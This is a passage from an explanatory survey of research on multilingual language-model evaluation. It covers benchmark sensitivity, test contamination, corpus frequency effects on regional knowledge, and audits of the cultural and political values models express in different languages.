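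In the first INCLUDE test, Romanou and colleagues kept the questions in their original language and varied only the instructions, which were in either that language or English, with or without a request to consider the region's culture. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored between 76.2% and 77.3%. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 32 billion parameters, ranged from 49.7% with local-language instructions to 60.0% with English ones, both with the cultural request. This gap is surprising for a multilingual model. A plausible reason is that Aya supports only 23 languages and the test includes 44, so it may not have understood some of the local-language instructions.

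The format mattered even more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With English instructions, it scored 70.7% when given five examples but only 56.0% when it had to reason step by step without examples. Two reports on the same model and questions could therefore differ by almost 15 points. Questionnaires about values are unstable for similar reasons, and they have no correct answers to check the results against.

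### Test questions in the corpus

If a test's questions and answers are in the corpus, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. This problem, called leakage or contamination, is hard to avoid because researchers publish tests on the web, where crawlers collect them. Researchers can search an open corpus for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. If the corpus is secret, they have to trust the developer or use questions newer than the model.

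Test designers have tried several ways to keep test answers out of training data. Xu and colleagues kept part of FewCLUE private. C-Eval's designers publish most of its questions without answers, and researchers submit their models' answers for grading. Withholding answers doesn't help if the same question appears with its answer on an exam-preparation site. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* describes LiveBench, which gets new problems every month. Such updates are harder in Yoruba or Lao, because new exam questions are scarcer and fewer people can check them.

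Native tests can also leak into training data. About 40% of the questions in the first INCLUDE test came from benchmarks that were already public. About 78% of the questions in INCLUDE-2.0 are new to benchmarks, but many could still have been on the web in exam papers. If so, a high score in the original language partly reflects whether the exam was in the crawled data. Translating a test does not remove the problem, because a model that has memorised an English MMLU question may also be able to answer its Swahili version through transfer.

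Leakage could be worst for the smallest languages. Kargaran and colleagues extended their sentence-matching score to 1,401 language-script combinations by using 103 Bible verses in each. Small-language corpora contain so much scripture that models have probably trained on these verses. If so, the scores could overstate how well the models handle other text in the language, such as a newspaper article.

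### Choosing tests for small base models

Before a long and expensive training run, developers compare corpora by training small models on them. Many tests are useless at this stage because all the small models just guess. Penedo and colleagues therefore chose tests systematically when they built FineWeb2. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on existing corpora in nine languages, and ran 197 zero-shot tests on them at regular intervals. They kept 84, using three measures:

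- The score should rise as training continues. The average rank correlation between training steps and scores had to be at least 0.5.
- Chance should have little effect. Four models trained on unfiltered text with different random settings had to have an average score at least 20 times its standard deviation. Tests with written answers were exempt because they are noisier.
- The best model should clearly beat guessing. Its final score minus the guessing rate had to be at least three times the standard deviation.

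The last two measures are needed together. If four models all guess and score very close to 25%, their scores vary little and easily pass the requirement on chance, but the test provides no information about the corpora. Penedo and colleagues also measured how often the ranking of models changed during training, but could not find a reliable limit for it.

For Chinese, some of the results were:

| Test | Rise with training (at least 0.5) | Average relative to noise (at least 20) | Lead over guessing relative to noise (at least 3) |
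|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | 0.91 | 117.9 | 21.9 |
| C-Eval | 0.75 | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| HellaSwag, translated | 0.87 | 70.6 | 22.0 |
| AGIEval, Chinese part | 0.46 | 98.8 | 15.9 |

CMMLU gives a much clearer signal than C-Eval, so it is better for comparing small Chinese models. Penedo and colleagues kept AGIEval, another collection of exam questions, even though it falls slightly short of the first limit.

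Penedo and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests by the probability of each answer's full text. Models early in training usually can't connect a letter such as B with the answer next to it, so tests that require letters give random results. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) found the same with Finnish. Of nine tasks tested zero-shot in both forms, seven met similar criteria with full-text answers, but only three did with letters. Penedo and colleagues usually divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, which was reasonable because all their models shared a tokenizer. For harder tests, such as translated MMLU, they used the empty-prompt correction.

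To combine tests with different guessing rates, they rescaled each score:

rescaled score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% on a test with four options into 20%, and anything below the guessing rate into zero. The results are then averaged within each type of task, such as reading comprehension or general knowledge, and then across types. Other papers have adopted the method, including *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which presents Arabic, Hindi and Turkish corpora.

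These choices affect what ends up in a corpus, because developers keep the filters that give the best scores. In Hindi, at least seven of the eight selected tests are translations of English ones. A filter could therefore give high scores by favouring pages about subjects common in English tests, even if it discards pages about Indian life. None of the 84 tests measures attitudes, so the scores might not change if a filter removed most Hindi writing about caste or religion.

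## What models know about different regions and why it varies by language

A model is more likely to recall a fact if many documents in its corpus contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models whose corpora are public. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were roughly ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were roughly 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

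Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents cause the recall. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. On questions that had few, the two models hardly differed, because the first had also got most of them wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training, which probably explains a small part of the difference.

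Adding another English corpus would not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five corpora, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora's counts. A fact about Chad that is rare in one corpus is therefore probably rare in the others.

### Frequency in newer models

Models newer than BLOOM follow the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

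recall quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for its frequency in the corpus. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the model's size. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32 works. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores. The study is correlational and covers only English, but it suggests that larger models still know much less about rare subjects than common ones.

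Open corpora allow more direct tests. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted country names in the corpus of Ai2's OLMo-2 models. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Chan and colleagues then asked models at different points in training which of two countries was larger. Early in training, models tended to choose the country with more mentions, for instance France over Brazil. When 163-million-parameter models were trained on text selected to mention countries about equally often, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned the right answers sooner. Selecting the text this way also changed its subjects, which may explain part of the effect.

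The largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, eventually learned to compare countries' areas, while those with 1 and 7 billion never did. Even after a model has learned a task, how often a country is mentioned can still affect the model's accuracy. Late in training, the small experimental models were more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions.

How often a culture appears in a corpus also affects what a model associates with it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked OLMo-7B about the food and clothing of 110 cultures and traced the answers to its corpus. The model named more culture-specific items it had memorised for cultures that appeared often in the corpus, and no such items for some that appeared rarely. It also tended to name extremely common items whatever the culture.

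### Differences between regions

The best-known test of regional knowledge is WorldBench (Moayeri and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on World Bank statistics for individual countries. Its main result, as quoted in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), was that error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Errors were also more common for poorer countries, according to *BRoverbs* (2025), a test of Portuguese proverbs. The World Bank publishes much the same set of statistics for almost every country, so a likely reason for the gap is that other websites repeat the American figures far more often.

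The models in that test are now old, but newer tests still find regional gaps:

- *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events over ten years, in 23 regions and 13 languages. All the models tested had substantial gaps between regions.
- *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model studied was better at checking claims from the Global North than from the Global South.
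- *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia.

In *ListQA*, models did at least as well on South America as on North America and Europe. The amount of web text each continent produces doesn't easily explain this, since only about 3% of Common Crawl's pages come from South American addresses. However, 78% of the questions concern North America, so the results for other continents come from much smaller samples, and the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model knows Africa.

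Everyday habits are a harder subject, because people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. *BLEnD* (2024) tests this knowledge across 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, with questions on topics such as food, family and leisure. It treats North and South Korea separately, although they share a language. One score for a less represented culture was only 12%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that reused these questions in multiple-choice form, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025. The model scored 97% for Britain and 95% for the United States, but 80% for Azerbaijan and 77% for Ethiopia. The best competing system averaged over 98%. The questions date from 2024, so some systems may have had access to the answers.

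The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic and the British ones in English. A low score for Ethiopia could therefore mean that a model knows little about Ethiopian life, or that it reads Amharic badly. To separate these explanations, researchers need to ask the same questions in two languages.

### Arab and Western names in two languages

Naous and Xu (2025) built such a test for Arabic and English in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. Their benchmark, CAMeL-2, contains 58,086 names of people, places, foods, drinks, authors, sports clubs and religious sites, each in Arabic and English. It also has 367 passages from Arabic social media posts, each with a gap for a name and an English translation made by hand. Two native Arabic speakers labelled names from Wikipedia as Arab, Western, other or not specific to a culture. Most of the Arab place names came from the map database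 OpenStreetMap.

The first task measures which names a model expects. In each passage only an Arab name makes sense, for example because the writer describes an Arab lunch. Naous and Xu compared the probability of an Arab name in the gap with that of a Western one:

bias score = share of comparisons in which the Western name is more probable

A model that fully used the context would score close to 0%. Scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, and fell to 15–30% for people's names and places. Food and drink remained difficult in both languages.

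For the second task, they put a name into the gap and asked the model to pick it out. These are some of the accuracies for Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters:

| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
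| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

Across all eight types, the model scored an average of 4.3 points higher on Western names than on Arab names in Arabic, and 0.6 points higher in English. In Arabic, the gap was large for places, women's names and sports clubs, but the model scored higher on Arab names for drinks and authors. The English scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap. For places, the model made about four times as many errors on Arab names as on Western ones in Arabic, and about thirteen times as many in English, though it made very few errors on places in English.

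The rarity of names in training data explains only a small part of why models' knowledge of different regions varies by language. Naous and Xu counted how often names appear in mC4, because the training corpora of most of these models are secret. Models did best on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did badly on some names that appeared fewer than ten times, as expected, but also on names that appeared more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

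Many of those very common names are also ordinary words. The Arabic name of the rice dish makloube also means "flipped", and one place name is also the word for "proposed". A count of either word therefore includes many sentences unrelated to the dish or the place. Among frequent Arab place names, Naous and Xu found that the largest models got close to 90% of those with a single meaning right, but barely 70% of those with several.

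Accuracy was lowest, at 40–60%, for countries where many place names are also ordinary Arabic words, and highest for countries such as Comoros, where many names come from another language. Western names rarely have a second meaning in Arabic because writers spell out their sound, as with "lasagna". The problem also mostly disappears when Arab names are written in English letters. Capital letters, which Arabic lacks, probably also help.

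Multilingual models can also confuse Arab names with unrelated words in Persian and Urdu, which use the Arabic script. For instance, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy on Arab places and foods was lower when the same strings were more frequent in other languages that use the Arabic script.

Tokenization makes ambiguity harder to resolve. If a word is a single token, as frequent words usually are, a model starts with the same internal numbers whether the word means a dish or "flipped", and can only use the surrounding words to work out which meaning applies. A rare foreign name splits into several tokens, and their unusual combination is a clue that the word is a name. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, and better on those made of several.

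With a larger Arabic vocabulary, a model needs less compute to process Arabic text, but more of these words become single tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on one-token names, and models with very large vocabularies did much worse. The models also differed in age, size and design, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between ambiguous and unambiguous names.

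The second task tests whether a model recognises makloube as a food when the name is already in the passage, not what it knows about the dish. But a model that misreads the name is unlikely to use what it knows about the dish, so an Arabic speaker may get a worse answer than the corpus would allow.

### How a fact reaches another language

Most facts in an English-heavy corpus appear in English far more often than in Arabic or Korean. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied which of these facts a model can also recall in other languages. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in training. Frequency mattered most. For groups of facts across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.93. For individual facts,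 a simple frequency threshold predicted recall with 60 to 84% accuracy, depending on the language.

To compare a language with English, Liu and colleagues calculated

consistency = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Liu and colleagues found that when the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too, so each language's consistency with English closely followed its accuracy. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 facts right in English and 30 in Arabic, and the 30 are all among the 80, consistency is 30/80, or 37.5%. English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly improved, and a large gap between English and most other languages remained at the end of training.

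Still, the model recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question, 209 in Arabic and only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English. Some could be lucky guesses, since many concerned continents or religions, where there are few possible answers.

The simplest explanation for how facts carry over between languages is shared tokens. "France" and "Paris" are the same strings in English and French, so English sentences about them also train the tokens that the model uses in French. Names that are similar but not identical, such as Catalan "Bulgària", may share some of their tokens. Consistent with this, recall in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish kept improving during training, while recall in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Greek levelled off early. Greek is related to English and Turkish is not, so script seems to have mattered more than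 language family.

Shared tokens can't explain much of the transfer into Arabic. Knowledge can also transfer through shared internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. If an Arabic question and its English translation produce similar numbers, the later layers can respond to both in a similar way. Liu and colleagues measured this similarity for rare facts and found it was higher for facts the model recalled correctly than for those it got wrong. But the similarity also rose during training for facts that the model continued to get wrong, so similar representations are not enough for correct recall.

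The third possibility is that English acts as a pivot. The model would convert an Arabic question into something close to English in its middle layers, retrieve the answer there, and convert it back into Arabic near the end. Similar representations across languages would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that used a form belonging to no language. A better test would check whether the words closest to the middle layers' representations are English even when the question and answer are not.

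Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which English was often the best language for asking about a country, even better than the country's own language. This is consistent with models pivoting through English, but also with models simply reading English better. In newer results from Romanou and colleagues, however, the leading commercial models answered local exam questions better in the original languages than in English translation.

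### Removing documents in two languages

Translated web pages could explain why a model's representations of different languages align. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the 2% of training documents that contained more than one language. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either German, French or Spanish.

Translation scores fell from 22.3 to 9.8 for two reasons. When asked for German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the ordinary model, and otherwise mostly left the text in English. The German it did write scored less than half as high on the same measure. It kept the general meaning but lost details, for example turning "kids" into "family".

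To find out why other abilities survived, Shao and colleagues looked inside the models. They took sentences and single words in two languages and checked how often the closest representation in the other language was the correct translation:

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, all documents | Words, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
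| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Both models matched sentences far better in the middle layers than in the first layers. Removing the mixed documents hardly changed this, but it made single-word matching much worse. A model can therefore learn that two sentences mean roughly the same thing even if they never appear together in its training data.

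The evidence is weaker for factual knowledge. When mixed-language documents were removed, the score on one test of answering questions across languages fell from 30.4 to 27.5, and on another it rose from 21.7 to 23.2. Both tests supply a passage that contains the answer, so they don't show whether a model can recall in German something it read only in English. All four languages also use the Latin script, and their many shared tokens could have kept the model's representations aligned. Removing mixed-language documents might do more harm in a model for English and Arabic, which use different scripts.

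### When the language of a question suggests a place

A model may not use a fact in every language, even if the fact is available in every language. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized models 20 advice questions on subjects such as health, business and education. The questions contained no cultural clues, and the researchers asked each one in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Another language model graded the answers. All five models scored highest in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

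Jain and Chopra then translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each to one of six cultures. The model usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language. A question in Hindi about starting a business might get an answer that assumes Indian conditions. This is often what the user wants, but a Hindi speaker in Toronto could get the wrong advice.

The language of a question also affected factual answers. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 questions about 29 regions and gave them to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about the same country varied significantly with the language, whereas adding random strings to the questions made much less difference. Translation errors could explain some of the variation. Jain and Chopra suggest that the effect depends on how much the training corpus contains about each culture in each language, but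 they did not examine any corpus.

In a much larger study, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) found the same link between language and place. They asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages about subjects such as family values or traditional dances "in region/place", and the model had to choose the place. Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official, with shares from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. The study also found a preference for Japanese culture, which is harder to explain.

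This tendency was stronger in languages with little text. In Assamese, 83% of answers named such a country, compared with 31% in English. Models also tended to name more different countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). This result fits an explanation based on frequency, because a corpus in a small language probably deals mostly with the places where people speak it.

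The choice of foreign countries fits less well. Among countries where the language of the answer isn't official, Japan was the most common choice for five of the eight models and tied with the United States for a sixth. Qwen named Japan 1,861 times and the United States 483 times. This comparison slightly understates how often the models named the United States, because its mentions in English answers don't count as foreign. But the models also named Japan often in English, 2,893 times in 10,560 answers across all eight.

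Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, from 0 (all one country) to 1 (perfectly even). The spread became less even after post-training in eleven of twelve comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after training on example answers and was 0.64 after further post-training. The model named 151 countries, up from 102, but a much larger share of its answers went to a few of them, above all Japan and the United States.

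The preference for Japan therefore seems to come largely from post-training, although some of the change may arise because base models respond differently to questions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not analyse the example answers, which may mention Japan unusually often or train models to name places that make a vivid short answer.

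## What surveys and audits find about the values models express

Researchers usually measure the values a model expresses by asking it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then checking whose answers are closest to the model's.

### How researchers compare a model with a country

The most common yardstick is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered family, religion, politics and morals in many countries since the 1980s. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map uses ten WVS measures to give each country two coordinates. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and two indexes, for autonomy and "post-materialism" (roughly, caring more about freedom and participation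 than about order and prices).

One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and depends on attitudes to religion, authority and the nation. The other runs from survival values, such as security and conformity, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies. It also points out that some survey questions, such as whether the respondent has signed a petition, are more about experience than values. These suit a language model badly because it has no such experience.

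Other audits use the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, motivation towards achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. His standard questionnaire has 24 questions.

An invented item shows how the comparison works. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable it is to move an elderly parent into a care home, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The average over all countries is 4.0, with a standard deviation between countries of 1.5. People in one country average 2.5. A model, asked in ten slightly different wordings, averages 7.0. Researchers put both on the same scale:

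standardised score = (answer − average of all countries) / standard deviation

The country gets −1.0 and the model +2.0, so they are three standard deviations apart. The researchers repeat this for the other items and combine the scores into two coordinates, with the same weights for people and models. If the model is at (3.0, 0.5) and the country at (−1.0, −2.5), the distance between them is √(4² + 3²), or 5. Identical scoring means that any gap comes from the answers, as *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) explains.

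The same average can come from very different sets of answers. If a country averages 5.5 on a 10-point question, most people may have answered 5 or 6, or half may have answered 1 and half 10. Some audits therefore compare the share of people who chose each answer with how often the model chooses it.

### Early results for GPT models

The best-known result comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024), which put the ten map questions, in English, to five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and compared their answers with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, the most distant country. The models consistently favoured self-expression but differed on the secular axis.

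Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" or something similar. Taken literally, this asks the model to estimate how a typical person would answer rather than to give its own opinion. Most people live in Asia and Africa, so answers that resemble those of Finns are a poor estimate. They still show what kind of person the model describes when the prompt doesn't name a country.

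Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 29% of countries, the match stayed the same or got worse. The distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, which suggests the model exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns.

Tao and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the Western default: the English prompts, the mix of text in the corpus, and the values of a development team based in the United States. They could not separate the effects of these three factors with their data.

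Much smaller models did not reproduce differences between countries. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models such as GPT-2 and a small BLOOM assigned to sentences like "In Egypt divorce is always justifiable" and to the same sentences with "never". Countries in the WVS disagree much more about some moral questions than about others, but none of the five models tested showed a significant match with that pattern. These models are far too old and small to represent current ones.

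In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) cites it as evidence that gaps remain even when a prompt tells the model which country to represent.

### Newer audits

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test of the GPT models with twelve models from several countries, again in English. Two refused too many questions to get a position. The other ten all landed on the self-expression side of the map. In this table, higher numbers mean more self-expression and more secular values:

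| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Yi-6B, a Chinese model, is closer to GPT-4o than Claude is. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as evidence against a simple explanation based on the corpus, because the Qwen models were trained on a lot of Chinese text. But those models were also trained on a lot of English text, and the questions were in English.

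Their other example is AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers. It refused to answer the question on national pride, so it has no valid position on the map. When they filled the gap with a neutral answer, the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. This is weak evidence too, both because of the missing answer and because AceGPT is adapted from Llama 2, whose corpus was almost 90% English.

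In a larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages. Whatever their origin, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

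Models that are more proficient in a language do not reliably match its speakers' values more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local opinion better, but Ai2's OLMo models and successive OpenAI models showed no consistent relationship. Since more text in a language usually improves a model's skill in it, these results suggest that adding Danish text would not by itself give a model Danish attitudes. However, the study covered only four European languages, two of them also widely spoken outside Europe, so its findings may not apply generally.

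People ask models for advice more often than they ask them to place themselves on a scale. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) therefore uses ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and care for parents, that end with "What should I do?" Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries. Each dilemma had one version for the United States and three for each of the other nine countries: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. This made 28 versions of each dilemma and 840 responses across the three models.

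Two other language models rated each response from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata rescaled a related WVS question to the same range and subtracted the country's score:

gap = rating of the advice − country's survey score

The average gap was +0.76, so the advice was more individualist than the survey answers. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The gap also varied widely by subject. It was +1.85 for a woman's career after marriage and +1.78 for arranged marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager, where the models tended to advise caution.

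By country, the gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-minded society. A simpler possibility is that the models give similar advice regardless of country, which could produce Japan's negative gap without a stereotype. Japan has the highest survey score of the ten countries (4.07) and Nigeria the lowest (1.94), so identical advice rated 3.6 would give gaps of about −0.5 for Japan and +1.7 for Nigeria, close to the real figures. Identical advice can't explain everything, because the models did adapt their advice somewhat and India's gap is small for a country with a score of 2.08.

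The size of the average gap is also uncertain. The audit compares ratings of advice with answers to survey questions, and although both use a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 on one is not necessarily equivalent to a 3 on the other. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.58. The audit also uses WVS question 45 for divorce, while Mohammadi and colleagues place the survey's moral questions, including divorce, at numbers 177 to 195. If the audit used the wrong question, its gaps for the two marriage dilemmas mean little. These problems also make differences between subjects within one country hard to interpret, but the comparison between models is safer because the audit compared all three with the same survey scores.

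### What the language of the question changes

Two of the versions in Jeripity Venkata's study name the country and differ only in language, so comparing them separates the effect of language from that of naming the country. Using the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, each by 0.14, and made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that naming a culture brought answers closer to local opinion than switching language did. Naming the culture in the local language worked no better than naming it in English.

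Language has clearer effects on judgments of politicians. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They first prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positive the writer was about the person. They also labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, to average the scores of people with similar politics.

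When asked in Chinese, models were on average more favourable to figures who support China and much less favourable to its critics. In Russian, they were more favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union. In English, French and Spanish, they preferred advocates of human rights, equality and minorities. The method has a weakness because each model also grades its own description. If a model reads a neutral Chinese text about a dissident as hostile, the score falls even though the description is no less favourable.

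These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work finds a less regular pattern. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured models' political leanings in 16 languages on 14 topics. The two languages that differed most on one topic were closer together on others, or reversed positions, so a language doesn't have one political lean across all topics.

Psychological tests have produced a similar dispute. MIT Sloan describes a study in which GPT and Baidu's ERNIE both reflected the culture of the language they were prompted in, whether English or Chinese. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) challenges the study's conclusions with an experiment that covers a broader range of topics and requires models to justify their answers.

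An answer that changes with the language can still be a poor match for the people who speak it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. For one of the four test sets, speakers of each language had judged the dilemmas independently. The models agreed best with the English speakers:

| Language | Agreement with its speakers (F1, from 0 to 1) |
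|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, because the test was written originally in each language. On another set of dilemmas, from China, models agreed with the Chinese judgments slightly better in Russian than in Chinese. Agreement in Hindi may be low because the models process Hindi less well or because the Hindi dilemmas are harder to judge, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models' values differ from Indian ones.

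The explanations accompanying the answers varied less. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning of Qwen-3.5-27B, the best performer. The most common approach in five languages was utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, while in Hindi it was an ethics of duty.

Farid and colleagues also searched the public training data of OLMo-2 for phrases from its answers. Only about 3% of the English text matched word for word. About 97% of the matching documents for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. The model therefore seems to draw on different text in each language while reasoning in similar ways. But as the researchers acknowledge, shared wording doesn't show that a document led the model to approve or condemn anything.

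### What the developer's country changes

Buyl and colleagues also grouped their results by where the developers were based. Models from Western countries were more positive about figures who stand for equality, minorities and human rights. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were less positive about these figures. Russian models were more favourable to figures who support Russia, and Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents.

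The differences were largest between Chinese models asked in Chinese and American models asked in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues also found differences among models from the same country. Progressive values were stronger in some American models than in others, and Chinese models aimed at an international market differed from those aimed at China.

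In a newer study, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked models about policies instead of people. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, each scored on one or more of Hofstede's dimensions. The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese ones tended to disagree, which counts as greater acceptance of unequal power.

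When each group of models answered in its home language, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. Negru and colleagues report that the models' values changed little when they switched languages. This seems to be strong evidence that models reflect their developer's country, but the comparison used only statements on which the two groups disagreed, so it can show the direction of the differences but not their size. If the groups had agreed on 250 of the 281 statements, for example, the result would depend on the other 31 and would not measure how similar the models were overall.

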